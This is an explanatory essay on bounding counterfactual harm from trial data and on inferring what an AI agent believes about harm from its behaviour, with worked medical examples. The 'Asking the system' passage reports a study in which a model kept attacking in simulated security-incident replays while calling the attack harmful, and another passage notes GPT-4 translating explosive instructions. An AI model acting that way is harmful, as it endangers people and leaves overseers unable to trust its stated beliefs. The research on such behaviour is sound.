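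It is often more plausible that people who would do well without a treatment are also more likely to do well with it. *Bounding Causal Effects for Ordinal Outcomes Under Positive Dependence* (2026) uses this kind of assumption, called positive dependence, to narrow the bounds in a stroke trial. Within 90 days, 59 of the 267 patients on usual care died, as did 49 of the 233 who also received treatment through an artery. If we consider only survival and ignore sampling error, the share of patients who would die with the treatment but survive without it could be anywhere from 0% to 21%. Positive dependence lowers the upper limit to 16%, the value under independence. But the assumption can fail badly, as in Mueller and Pearl's invented example, where the drug would kill every man who would have survived without it.

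A *parametric model* uses a formula to relate the outcomes. For example, each patient might have two hidden health scores, one for each action, and survive if the score for the chosen action is high enough. If the scores follow normal distributions, a trial determines the survival thresholds but not the correlation between a patient's two scores, because nobody observes the same patient's outcomes under both actions. With p_0 = 0.5 and p_a = 0.8, the harm is 0.2 if the correlation is −1, 0.1 if it is 0, about 0.04 if it is 0.5, and 0 if it is 1.

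In *Is the treatment beneficial?* (2026), raising the assumed correlation from 0 to 0.5 lowers the estimated share of patients whom the treatment leaves worse off from about 14% to 7%. *Causal inference with ordinal outcomes* (2026) also assumes a link and checks how the results change under other links. Such checks are useful, but the data can't show which correlation is right. Models without an explicit correlation still need a link. One analysis in the pawnshop study assumes that every borrower would keep the same rank under both payment schemes, and in the dose-response model that Richens and colleagues use, the form of the equations determines the link.

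Sawant and Stensrud regard assumptions that connect outcomes under different actions as untestable in principle. Data cannot test the connection itself, but they can refute an assumption that also restricts average outcomes, as monotonicity does.

### Giving one patient both treatments

A *crossover trial* gives each patient both treatments in random order. This is possible for recurring problems such as migraine. As with Holland's light switch, we can treat the two results as a pair of potential outcomes only if nothing else has changed and the first treatment has worn off. We also have to assume that the patient would respond to the same treatment in the same way each time.

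Chance variation alone can violate the last assumption. Suppose every migraine has a 50% chance of clearing within two hours, and a pill has no effect. In a crossover trial that covers one untreated and one treated attack per patient, 25% of patients will recover without the pill but not with it. Someone who read these results as pairs of potential outcomes would wrongly conclude that the pill harms a quarter of patients.

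We can test parts of the assumption. If a patient gets the same treatment twice and the results differ, the patient's response isn't constant. Comparing patients who received the treatments in opposite orders can reveal an average effect of time or of the earlier treatment. With many periods per patient, we can also estimate each patient's success rates, treat each patient as a separate group, and apply Kallus's bounds. If the responses are constant, these bounds give the exact harm. But if a patient's migraines clear half the time with or without the pill, the harm could be anything from 0 to 50% of attacks.

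### Running the same seed twice

Computer simulations appear to avoid this difficulty because we can rerun them. A simulator generates chance events from a *seed*, a number that determines the whole sequence of random numbers. After simulating one action, we can reset the seed and simulate the other, apparently on the same patient under the same conditions.

The result depends on how the program uses the random numbers. Suppose two programs each draw a number u between 0 and 1 for every patient, and an untreated patient lives if u is below 0.5. In the first program, a treated patient lives if u is below 0.8. Everyone who lives untreated also lives with treatment, so the harm is 0. In the second program, a treated patient lives if u is at least 0.2. Patients with u below 0.2 live untreated but die with treatment, so the harm is 0.2. Both programs have success rates of 0.5 without treatment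 and 0.8 with it.

Replay gives the right answer if we are studying the program itself, as with a computer game. But if the program represents a hospital, we can't determine which version is correct by comparing the program's survival rates with the hospital's. The harm we calculate then depends on a programming choice that may have been made for reasons unrelated to medicine.

Programmers can also break the link between two runs by accident. If one action causes the simulator to draw an extra random number, every later event uses a different number from the sequence. The runs then share a seed but not the same chance events. Giving each event its own sequence fixes this, but the programmer must still decide how each number determines the outcome under each action.

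One widely used rule is the *Gumbel-max model*, which Oberst and Sontag proposed for counterfactual questions. Each possible outcome gets a score equal to the logarithm of its probability plus a random number drawn from a Gumbel distribution, and the outcome with the highest score occurs. To replay the event under another action, one changes the probabilities but keeps the random numbers. The model satisfies *counterfactual stability*, which means that the outcome changes to an alternative only if the new action multiplies the alternative's probability by a larger factor than the original outcome's.

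With only two outcomes, the Gumbel-max model always gives the smallest harm compatible with the success rates. Treatment 2 raises the probability of survival from 0.5 to 0.8, so under the model a patient who would live untreated can't die on treatment 2, and the harm is zero. The model therefore rules out the allergy, even though it fits the trial perfectly.

### Bounding over every compatible model

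Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, object to relying on one such model when many others fit the same data. In a *Markov decision process*, the current state and the action taken determine the probability of each possible next state. Researchers replay these processes to work out whether a different decision, for example about a patient's treatment, would have led to a better result. They have begun to apply similar methods to language models.

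The method of Zhang and colleagues searches exactly over all compatible causal models. This soon becomes impractical here, because a process with only ten states and two actions allows 10²⁰ rules for what happens next. Lally and colleagues start from this method and prove that exact formulas can replace the search when there are no hidden common causes. Their method ran 4 to 251 times faster than the Gumbel-max approach.

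A three-state process illustrates how the methods differ. From state 0, the process moves to states 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. From state 1, it moves to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. Suppose we see it move from state 0 to state 1, and ask how likely it would have been to move to state 2 had it started in state 1. Models compatible with these probabilities and the observed move can give any answer from 0 to 1. The Gumbel-max model gives 0.65.

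Lally and colleagues consider 0.65 unreasonable. They argue that because the process could have moved from state 0 to state 2 but didn't, state 2 shouldn't be more likely in the imagined case than its ordinary probability of 0.6. They combine counterfactual stability with their own version of monotonicity, under which an outcome that occurred can't be less likely in the imagined case than it ordinarily is, and a possible outcome that didn't occur can't be more likely. In the example, these assumptions reduce the range to exactly 0.6.

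The narrower bounds help with planning, because wide bounds at each step soon leave the result of a long sequence almost completely uncertain. Lally and colleagues chose the policy with the best worst-case reward within their bounds, and found such policies more robust than those based on the Gumbel-max model. But these policies protect only against causal models that satisfy the added assumptions. Counterfactual stability alone sets the harm of treatment 2 to zero, so the narrower bounds exclude its true harm of 10 per hundred. Allowing for a hidden allergy requires the wider bounds, from 0 to 20 per hundred.

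## What an AI system's behaviour shows about the harm it expects

An AI system that learns from recorded outcomes faces the same uncertainty as an investigator, because many causal models fit those outcomes and the system may have learned any of them. It can therefore expect its actions to do more or less harm than they really do. A medical AI that knows every survival rate could expect treatment 2 to harm anywhere from 0 to 20 patients per hundred, when the true number is 10. This expectation matters for judging whether the system did harm knowingly and for predicting whether it would avoid harmful treatments in another hospital.

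### Describing an agent by a causal model

Bellot and colleagues represent these expectations with the agent's own structural causal model, which may differ from the true one. The model contains the agent's decision, the information the agent receives beforehand, the outcome it tries to improve and possibly other variables. A *belief* is any probability that follows from this model. If 80% of patients recover after decision d in the model, the agent believes that d gives a patient an 80% chance of recovery. The agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to its model.

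A set of equations can represent a system's beliefs if it tracks what the system does, even if nothing inside the system looks like those equations. But beliefs about harm are harder to attribute than beliefs about recovery. An agent that maximises expected recovery needs only the success rate of each decision. If we changed its model so that decision d harmed more people and benefited an equal number of additional people, its choices would stay the same. Such an agent may have no definite belief about harm, in which case the belief in the causal model would correspond to nothing in the system.

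To connect the agent's model with the data, Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent is *grounded*. A grounded agent's beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct, in that for each possible decision, its model gives the recorded variables the same joint distribution as they really have after that decision. This might be a reasonable assumption about a system that learned by trial and error in the same environment, but an observer can't see directly whether it holds. A grounded agent is right about everything a perfect experiment on its decisions could show, but it may still be wrong about how one patient's potential outcomes are related to each other.

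### Two agents with the same record

Bellot and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented medical AI that chooses between two treatments, d = 0 and d = 1. Each patient has a blood-pressure reading Z, either 0 or 1, which the treatment does not affect. Patients fall into five equally common types.

| Patients per 100 | Reading Z | Outcome under d = 0 | Outcome under d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
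| 20 | 1 | does not recover | recovers |
| 20 | 1 | recovers | recovers |
| 20 | 0 | does not recover | recovers |
| 20 | 0 | recovers | does not recover |
| 20 | 0 | does not recover | does not recover |

The success rate is 0.4 under d = 0 and 0.6 under d = 1. If d = 0 is the default, d = 1 harms the patients in the fourth row, who make up 20 of every 100.

Now suppose that every patient starts taking a second drug, which sets the reading to 1. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that both produce the table above but make different predictions for this new situation. The numbers below follow from the models' equations.

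| Per 100 patients, with every reading set to 1 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Recover under d = 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Recover under d = 1 | 80 | 40 |
| Recover under d = 0 but not under d = 1 | 0 | 60 |

An agent with model A would choose d = 1 in the new situation, and an agent with model B would choose d = 0. Before the second drug arrived, nobody could have told the two agents apart by watching them. They agreed about every success rate and about the harm of d = 1. But once the second drug is in use, one agent expects d = 1 to harm nobody, and the other expects it to harm 60 of every 100 patients.

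Bellot and colleagues' main results concern predictions of this kind. They prove a condition under which an observer can rule out a decision in a new environment, because every model that fits the data ranks it below some alternative. The condition is easier to meet if the new situation was already common in the old data. It fails here for both treatments, since the advantage of d = 1 over d = 0 could be anything from −0.4 to 0.8. If the agent knows that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, its past behaviour places no limit on which treatment it will prefer.

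### Why harm is easier to bound than fairness

In the original environment, an agent's behaviour reveals more about its expectations of harm than about its expectations of fairness. Bellot and colleagues measure fairness by comparing how people in one group, defined by an attribute such as sex or race, fare under a decision with how they would have fared under the same decision had they belonged to another group. The *counterfactual fairness gap* is the success rate they would have had minus the success rate they do have, both according to the agent's model.

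Grounding fixes the group's actual success rate, but the other rate can still be anything from 0 to 1, because the agent's decisions change how people are treated, not their sex or race. If 70% of a group succeed, the gap (the other rate minus the actual one) lies between −0.7 and 0.3. The interval always contains zero, so an observer can never establish that the agent expects to treat a group unfairly. The observer also cannot establish that the agent expects to come close to treating the group fairly, because the interval is always 1 wide.

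The two models of the medical AI differ in this way. Treat the blood-pressure reading as the attribute, and consider the patients with a reading of 0. Under d = 1, a third of them recover. If their reading were 1 instead, two thirds of them would recover according to model A, but none would according to model B. The gap is therefore +1/3 in model A and −1/3 in model B.

Harm compares a person's outcomes under two decisions, and grounding fixes the average outcome under each. Bellot and colleagues define the *counterfactual harm gap* as the agent's own estimate of counterfactual harm. The bounds on actual harm carry over unchanged to what a grounded agent can believe about a decision d:

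max(0, p_0 − p_d) ≤ expected harm ≤ min(p_0, 1 − p_d)

This interval is at most half as wide as the one for fairness.

The contrast explains two statements by Bellot and colleagues that seem to conflict. They write in their introduction that an AI's perception of fairness and harm "can provably not be inferred" from its behaviour alone, but later write that its beliefs about harm "can be inferred approximately from data". Both statements are right about harm if the first means that behaviour doesn't usually determine an exact value. The first holds in a much stronger sense for fairness.

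### An error in the published bounds

The bounds above are not the ones printed in Theorem 6 of the preprint by Bellot and colleagues, which contains a mistake. In the notation used here, the printed version is

max(0, p_0 + p_d − 1) ≤ expected harm ≤ min(p_0, p_d)

These bounds are correct for a different quantity, the share of people who would do well under both decisions. The proof correctly reduces harm to the probability that Y_0 = 1 and Y_d = 0. It then cites Tian and Pearl's results but uses the bounds for the probability that Y_0 = 1 and Y_d = 1.

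The medical example shows that the printed bounds are wrong. Among patients with a reading of 1, half recover under d = 0 and all recover under d = 1. Nobody can be worse off under a treatment that cures everyone, so the harm of d = 1 in this group is 0. The corrected formula gives a lower limit of max(0, 0.5 − 1) = 0 and an upper limit of min(0.5, 1 − 1) = 0. The printed formula gives 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5 and min(0.5, 1) = 0.5, which would mean that the treatment harms exactly half of these patients, but that half is the group who recover either way.

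The mistake would matter to anyone who used the formula to monitor a system. For a drug that kills every patient, the printed bounds give a harm of zero, when the true harm is the share of patients who would have lived without it. For treatments 1 and 2 in the opening example, the printed bounds put the harm between 30 and 50 patients per hundred instead of between 0 and 20.

However, a grounded agent's belief about harm still has bounds, which usually don't narrow it to a single value. People who do well under the default either also do well under d or are harmed by it, so the harm equals p_0 minus the share who do well under both. The corrected interval therefore has the same width as the printed one but different endpoints.

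### Using what the agent knows about groups

An observer who ignores blood pressure can conclude only that the agent expects d = 1 to harm between 0 and 40 patients per hundred, since min(0.4, 1 − 0.6) = 0.4. But grounding covers the reading as well as the outcome, so the agent must also be right about the success rates in each group. In the group with a reading of 1, the expected harm is exactly 0. In the other group, a third of patients recover under each treatment, so the expected harm is between 0 and one third. That group contains 60 of every hundred patients, so the overall range narrows from 0–40 to 0–20 patients per hundred.

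This is the same averaging over groups that Kallus used for job seekers, applied here to a belief. The range can't shrink further without new information. The five types of patient in the table give a harm of 20 per hundred. An agent could instead believe that, among patients with a reading of 0, the same 20 recover under d = 0 and d = 1, and the other 40 never recover. It would then expect no harm, and all its predictions about the effects of its decisions would still be correct.

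### What the agent's choices contribute to the bounds

The harm bounds depend only on the success rates p_0 and p_d, not on what the agent prefers. Agents grounded in the same hospital therefore have the same interval, whether they are cautious, reckless or pick treatments by tossing a coin. If the grounding assumption is correct, an observer could find the same interval by running a trial, without ever seeing the agent act.

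The agent's decisions matter only as a source of data. Bellot and colleagues show that the observer can work out the effects of each decision from ordinary logs if the agent takes each possible decision at least some of the time in every situation, as it might while exploring. If the agent always gives the same treatment, the logs contain nothing about the alternative, and the observer has to learn p_0 or p_d from another source.

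The logs also lack the information that patients' own choices supplied in Mueller and Pearl's example. In Bellot and colleagues' setting, the observer sees all the information the agent receives, so two patients who look the same to the observer also look the same to the agent. Which of them gets the drug therefore does not depend on how either would respond to it.

An observer can therefore seldom tell which of two actions a grounded agent considers more harmful. With a common default, the observer can be certain only if p_0 + p_b − p_a > 1, which is also the condition under which a trial proves that a is more harmful. Whenever the trial does not prove which action is more harmful, grounded agents can rank the two differently.

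### Agents with slightly wrong beliefs or different goals

Few real systems will have exactly correct beliefs about their environment. Bellot and colleagues therefore allow *approximate grounding*, where the agent's probabilities may differ from the true ones by up to a chosen amount. They measure the difference by the total variation distance, which is the smallest share of probability that has to be moved to turn one distribution into the other. In the medical example they set the limit at 0.1 and recalculated the worst case for the agent's preference between the treatments in the situation with the second drug. It went from −0.4 to −0.55 for d = 1, and from −0.8 to −0.88 for d = 0. They found these figures by random sampling, which tends to miss extreme cases. An exact calculation gives −0.6 and −0.9.

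The same allowance doubles the range for harm in the original environment. The agent might wrongly believe that, out of every hundred patients, d = 1 fails for 10 with a reading of 1, all of whom would recover under d = 0. It might also believe that d = 0 cures 30 with a reading of 0, instead of 20, and that d = 1 would cure none of those 30. It would then expect 40 patients per hundred to be worse off under d = 1, so the range is 0–0.4 again, as it was before the observer separated the groups.

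Small errors in an agent's estimates can also reverse its ranking. With success rates of 0.5 untreated, 0.2 under a and 0.8 under b, a fully grounded agent must expect a to do more harm, but the deciding sum is 1.1, only just above 1. If each of the agent's three estimates could be off by 0.1, the sum in its own model might be as low as 0.8, and it could expect b to do more harm. The ranking would hold if each estimate were off by no more than about three percentage points.

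The agent may also be pursuing a different outcome from the one the observer records. For example, a medical AI might have learned a notion of health during training that usually, but not always, agrees with the recorded test results. Bellot and colleagues suppose that at least a share α of the patients recorded as healthy are also healthy by the agent's own standard. With α = 0.9, the worst cases for the agent's preference are −0.64 and −0.82. With α = 0, both are −1, so an observer can learn nothing from the agent's behaviour.

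We can ask the same question about harm by the agent's own standard of health. The assumption guarantees only that the agent counts at least α·p_d of all patients as healthy after d. Up to 1 − α·p_d may be unhealthy by its standard, and all of these patients might have been healthy by that standard without treatment. For treatment 2, this raises the upper limit on harm from 20 to 28 patients per hundred. The lower limit is zero for every action, however deadly, because the assumption doesn't cover patients whom the records count as unhealthy, and the agent might count them all as healthy. For action a, which has a success rate of 0.2, harm could be anywhere from 0 to 82 per hundred by the agent's standard, whereas it is at least 30 by the recorded standard.

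If an observer could also assume that the agent agrees with at least 90% of the recorded failures, they would recover part of the lower limit. The agent would then have to count at least 45% of untreated patients as healthy and at most 28% of those who received a, so it would expect a to harm at least 17 of every 100 patients. An observer's conclusions about the harm the agent expects depend heavily on such assumptions about its goal, which success rates can't confirm.

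### What a consistent choice reveals

The bounds ignore the agent's preferences, so an observer might hope to learn more from those preferences. Suppose that a medical AI always chooses treatment 1 over treatment 2, even though 80% of patients survive on either. This might suggest that the AI expects treatment 2 to do more harm and wants to avoid that harm.

This explanation fits the choices. Suppose the agent scores each treatment as Richens and colleagues propose, by its survival rate minus a weight λ times the harm the agent expects from it. With λ = 1 and the harms from the original story, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

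A second agent gives no weight to what would have happened without treatment, but applies an extra penalty of 0.5 to each death on treatment 2, perhaps because deaths from allergic reactions lead to lawsuits. One patient in five dies on treatment 2, so the treatment scores 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.7. The two agents' scores match for each treatment, so they will make the same choices between the treatments, including choices to give each with some probability.

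The two explanations match because half of the patients who die on treatment 2 would have lived untreated, so a penalty of 1 for each patient harmed equals, on average, a penalty of 0.5 for each death. We can convert any weight on harm into a penalty per death by multiplying it by the share of the dead who would otherwise have lived. In the explanation that penalises harm, that share is a belief about potential outcomes, whereas in the one that penalises deaths, it is only a factor in the size of the penalty.

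Changing the environment can distinguish the two agents. Suppose a new strain of the disease kills everyone who goes untreated, while both treatments still save 80%. Neither treatment can harm anyone now, so the agent that cares about harm becomes indifferent between them, while the agent with the fixed cost still prefers treatment 1. But an observer who sees the agent become indifferent can't rule out that the cost of a death varies with the disease. A court, for example, might award less when the patient had no chance without treatment. Observing the agent in more environments will eliminate more explanations, but only if the observer also limits how complicated the agent's costs may be.

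Even an observer who is certain that the agent dislikes harm can't separate how much harm it expects from how much weight it gives to harm. Suppose we gradually reduce the survival rate on treatment 1, and the agent switches to treatment 2 when the rate reaches 75%. At that point, λ times the difference in expected harm must equal 0.05. The agent may expect treatment 2 to harm 10 more patients per hundred than treatment 1 and give harm a weight λ of 0.5, or expect it to harm 5 more and give harm a weight of 1. Grounding narrows the possibilities a little, because the agent can't expect treatment 2 to harm more than 20 patients per hundred, so λ must be at least 0.25.

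### The same ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the study of how to infer what an agent is pursuing from what it does. Its methods take an agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and look for the reward function behind it. This is difficult because several reward functions usually lead to the same policy, as Skalse (2025) shows in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The reward is therefore only partially identifiable, much as harm is when we have only success rates. The concern for harm and the extra penalty on deaths are two reward functions that lead to the same policy.

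Whether the ambiguity matters depends on the purpose. Skalse notes that someone who wants to copy an agent's behaviour doesn't need to identify its true motives. A hospital that wanted software to reproduce a good doctor's choices between treatments 1 and 2 could use either explanation, but it would need the right one to predict what the doctor would do about the new strain.

These methods also need a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how an agent's reward leads to its choices. Most of them assume some form of nearly optimal choice. Skalse argues that no such model will describe human behaviour perfectly, and therefore asks how large an error in the inferred reward can result from a small error in the model. For the two treatments, the error can be large. An agent that puts survival on treatment 1 at 80.1% instead of 80% will choose treatment 1 every time, even if it doesn't care about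 harm. An agent that breaks ties by picking the first item on a list will do the same. A thousand identical choices between equally successful treatments are therefore weak evidence of concern for harm. The point at which the agent switches is better evidence, because a slight error can't explain why it would give up five lives per hundred, although an error of five percentage points could.

### Testing what an agent intends

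A more direct approach is to change the situation and see whether the agent changes its behaviour. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to define intention. Roughly, an agent takes an action in order to cause an outcome if it would stop preferring that action once another action was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, Alice, who waters her plants to make them grow, would stop if they were certain to grow anyway.

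An observer can apply the test without knowing the agent's goals. Ward and colleagues discuss an AI trained on levels of the video game CoinRun where the coin was always at the far right. When other researchers put the coin in front of it, the AI ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, so it had not been running there to get the coin. An AI trained with coins in many places did change course. In another example, a user tells the language model GPT-4 of a suspected heart attack and asks about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 tells the user to call for help and not attempt self-treatment. When the user adds that an ambulance is on its way, GPT-4 recommends the aspirin. By this test, its first reply was meant to get the user medical help.

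The test does not measure expected harm, because an agent can foresee harm without intending it. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so destroying the car was a side effect and not his aim. The test would give the same result if Bob did not know the car was there. Likewise, it would classify an AI that gives treatment 2 to save lives as not intending any deaths, whether the AI expected to harm nobody or 20 patients per hundred.

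The test is more useful for finding out whether an agent chooses treatment 1 to avoid harm. We would have to remove the harm from treatment 2 while keeping its survival rate at 80%, and see whether the agent still avoids treatment 2. For instance, the allergy could now strike only patients whom the disease would have killed. If we cured the allergy instead, survival on treatment 2 would rise to 100% and any agent that values survival would switch. An agent that learns only from outcomes couldn't notice a change in which patients the allergy strikes, since every success rate would be the same as before.

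A language model could respond to this harm, because an investigator can describe the mechanism in words. The investigator would present two versions of the case with identical survival rates, but the allergy would kill patients who needed no treatment in only one of them. If the system avoids treatment 2 only in that version, a fixed penalty per death can't explain its choices, because the number of deaths is the same in both. This would be good evidence that the system responds to harm when somebody describes it, but it would not show how much harm the system expects when given only the survival rates.

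Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test agrees with an agent's real reasons if the agent responds optimally to every change in its environment and changes its policy only when the new one is strictly better. They argue that GPT-4 comes close enough to this for the test to be useful, but they also report a case where a literal reading of the result is misleading. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The more natural explanation is that the added remark made the request look more dangerous, whereas the literal reading implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user how to make explosives.

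An agent may also have several reasons for an action. Someone who gives to charity to help people, impress friends and pay less tax might still give if only one of these benefits came without the gift. Likewise, an AI that avoided treatment 2 because of both harm and lawsuits might still avoid it if it no longer caused harm. Ward and colleagues address this by fixing sets of outcomes together, but they concede that checking every relevant set is infeasible in practice.

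### Asking the system

If a language model's answers about the harm it expects reliably reflected the beliefs behind its actions, there would be no need to infer those beliefs from its behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated replays of a security incident at the UK AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model often called an attack harmful when asked about it separately. Information that the target was a real person made this answer more common but did not make the model attack less often.

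A single set of beliefs could produce both results if the system expected harm but gave it little weight. The system might instead answer questions from one set of beliefs and act on another. In that case no single causal model describes the system, and bounds that assume a single model apply at most to the beliefs that guide its actions.

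## Choosing when harm can only be bounded

A system that expects an action to do harm may still take it, depending on how much weight it gives to harm. Richens and colleagues make this weight explicit in their *harm-penalised utility*, which scores an action by

score(a) = E[U_a] − λ · harm(a vs 0)

The number λ is the agent's *harm aversion*, and λ = 0 gives ordinary expected utility. The score also equals E[U_0] + benefit − (1 + λ) · harm, by the identity between benefit and harm. An agent with λ = 1 therefore accepts an extra unit of harm only if it comes with at least two extra units of benefit.

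Harm aversion differs from risk aversion. Richens and colleagues imagine that Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 to the return for certain, or cancel the investment and give back the $80. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the clever trade. It enlarges the investment if the penalty is small and cancels it if the penalty is large, because it treats the market's variance as something it caused. A harm-averse assistant compares each option with leaving the investment alone. It never cancels, and once its harm aversion λ exceeds about 12, it makes the clever trade instead of multiplying the investment by 20.

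The harm is easy to calculate here because we know how Alice's potential outcomes are linked. The market moves the same way however much she invests, so investing 20 times as much turns a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000.

### Objectives that score only outcomes

Most learning systems have no term for harm in their objective. They maximise the average of some function J(a, x, y) of the action, the context and the outcome. Expected utility, cost functions and rewards learned from human feedback all have this form. Richens and colleagues call this a *factual* objective, and three of their theorems concern whether such an objective can avoid needless harm.

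The theorems use two definitions. An action is *strictly harmful* if another action has at least as much expected utility and does less harm. For example, treatment 2 is strictly harmful when treatment 1 is available. An objective is strictly harmful if at least one policy that maximises it sometimes takes a strictly harmful action.

*Outcome dependence* means that, for any two of the actions being compared, the best outcome under each is better for the user than the worst outcome under the other. A patient's utility meets this condition if living on either treatment is better than dying on the other. The condition fails for someone who would rather die treated than live untreated. Without outcome dependence, one action is at least as good as the other whatever happens, and the agent has nothing to learn from outcomes.

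Theorem 2 states that the harm-penalised utility is never strictly harmful if λ is positive. If another action had at least as much expected utility and did less harm, it would have a higher score, so the agent would have chosen it.

Theorem 3 concerns an agent that maximises the user's expected utility. If that utility is outcome dependent for the default and one other action, some change in how outcomes arise makes the objective strictly harmful. Richens and colleagues construct an environment where both actions have the same expected utility but only the non-default action can harm anyone, so the agent has no reason to avoid that action.

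Theorem 4 extends the conclusion to every factual objective, given outcome dependence for the default and two other actions. The argument has five steps:

1. A factual objective scores an action using only how often each outcome follows it in each context.
2. Outcome dependence allows an environment where the two non-default actions have equal expected utility and neither has a certain outcome.
3. In that environment, changing which patients one action fails can raise or lower its harm without changing any success rate or the harm of the other action.
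4. The objective gives both actions the same scores before and after this change.
5. Its preferred action is therefore the more harmful one in at least one version of the environment. If it has no preference, it allows the more harmful action in both.

Treatments 1 and 2 illustrate the last three steps. Their survival rates fit the original story, but they also fit a population where treatment 1 harms 20 patients per hundred and treatment 2 harms nobody. An agent whose objective adds an extra penalty for deaths on treatment 2 chooses the less harmful treatment in the original story and the more harmful one in the second population. Retraining the agent in the second population would not help, because the outcome data would be the same.

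Richens and colleagues write that agents without counterfactual reasoning are "guaranteed to pursue harmful policies" after certain changes. This is too strong for agents that maximise expected utility. A strictly harmful action has an alternative with at least as much expected utility, so these agents can choose it only when the two are exactly tied. Theorem 3 shows only that they might choose the harmful action. An objective that differs from the user's utility can lead an agent to choose a harmful action even without a tie, as the penalty on treatment 2 does.

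Theorem 4 also requires that the agent can't choose the default, a restriction that appears in the proof but not in the statement. An objective that rewarded only the default action would never help anyone, but it would also never be strictly harmful, because the default does zero harm and no action can do less.

Theorem 2 assumes that the agent knows the true causal model, so an agent that uses the harm-penalised utility still needs evidence about how the treatments work.

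### The aripiprazole study

Richens and colleagues apply their score to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They take a dose-response model from a published meta-analysis of randomised trials in patients with schizoaffective disorder. The outcome is the improvement in a patient's symptoms on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale, and the default is a dose of zero. The model is

y = θ₁a + θ₂f(a) + ε

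where a is the daily dose in milligrams and f is a smooth curve. At higher doses the second term cancels more and more of the gain from the first. The coefficients θ₁ and θ₂ vary at random around their estimated averages, and ε covers all other variation.

The average improvement is greatest at 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. The model implies that a dose somewhat lower than 19.3 mg would reduce harm by 90% and the average improvement by only 2%. Richens and colleagues conclude that ignoring harm can lead to needlessly harmful doses.

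These percentages make the harm look larger than it is. The published parameters imply an average harm of about 0.005 points per patient at 19.3 mg, compared with an average improvement of about 10.4 points. That is why even a λ of 100 lowers the dose by only 2 mg.

The harm figures also depend heavily on how the model links one patient's results at different doses, and the trials can't confirm that link. The model gives each patient the same random values at every dose, so ε cancels out when we compare the patient on the drug with the same patient off it. If ε instead had a standard deviation of 10 points and took an independent value at each dose, the predicted results at every dose would stay the same, but the average harm at 19.3 mg would rise to about 2 points, roughly 400 times as much. The best dose with λ = 100 would then be zero.

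Another assumption of the harm calculation is that the random coefficients describe differences between patients. In a meta-analysis, they usually describe differences between trials.

The choice of link affects an example meant to show that risk aversion can be harmful. Richens and colleagues add a source of variation that is largest in untreated patients and shrinks as the dose rises. They report that an agent that penalises variance then chooses a dose that is both less effective and more harmful than the dose with the greatest average effect. This is true if a single random number accounts for all the variation in a patient's outcomes. If the new variation has its own random number, as in their equation, the agent's dose is less effective but also less harmful, so it is not strictly harmful.

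### A score that the trial leaves open

The obvious objection to the harm-penalised utility is that it depends on the amount of harm, which the data don't determine. Suppose that half of patients survive untreated and 60% survive on action a, so p_0 = 0.5 and p_a = 0.6. Action a then harms between 0 and 40 patients per hundred. With λ = 1, it scores 0.6 if it harms nobody and 0.2 if it harms as many as possible, while the default scores 0.5. Action a is therefore better than the default only if it harms fewer than 10 patients per hundred, and the trial can't show whether it does.

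A smaller λ can avoid the problem. Up to λ = 0.25, action a scores at least as well as the default even with the greatest possible harm. Above 0.25, the best choice depends on the unknown amount of harm.

*Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (Scauda, Freidling and Zhao, 2026) cites a result by Koch and Imai that shows how general the difficulty is. An experiment identifies the difference in expected loss between two policies if and only if the loss is a sum of terms, one for each potential outcome. Harm depends on two potential outcomes jointly, so a penalty for it violates this condition.

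*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a harm penalty to sequences of decisions. The method estimates the harm behind each recorded outcome, subtracts a penalty, and trains a standard algorithm on the adjusted data. Estimating the harm requires an assumption about the unrecorded outcomes.

When the causal model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper bound on harm in the score. If an action then scores at least as well as the default, its benefit must be at least 1 + λ times its harm, because the true harm can't exceed the bound. This guarantee covers only comparisons with the default, so the agent may still pick the more harmful of two treatments.

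The table gives the scores for four possible success rates, with p_0 = 0.5 and λ = 1. The least possible harm is zero in every row.

| Success rate of the action | Greatest possible harm | Score with least harm | Score with greatest harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Both scores rise with the success rate, and this is true for any p_0 and any λ of zero or more. The two scores are

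best case: p_a − λ · max(0, p_0 − p_a)

worst case: p_a − λ · min(p_0, 1 − p_a)

Raising an action's success rate p_a increases the first term of each formula and never increases the harm we subtract. So if we have only experimental rates and compare every action with the same default, scoring by the best case, the worst case, or any fixed average of the two ranks the non-default actions by success rate. Treatments 1 and 2 tie under all of these rules.

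Harm can then change only the choice between acting and keeping the default. The best-case rule makes this choice the same way as expected utility, recommending action whenever p_a exceeds p_0. The worst-case rule is stricter and, in the example, recommends action only if the success rate is at least 75%.

Covariates or knowledge of the mechanism can make harm affect the ranking. In the earlier blood test example, actions a and b had equal success rates, but b harmed 20 of every 100 patients and a harmed none. With λ = 1, a scores 0.8 and b scores 0.6.

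### Three cautious rules for one patient

Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, start from a different place but reach nearly the same problem. They assign a value u_g to saving a patient who would die without treatment, and a loss u_l to killing a patient who would live without it. If the outcome would be the same either way, treatment changes the utility only by its cost, which is zero in what follows.

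If we knew the harm, the best rule would be to treat whenever

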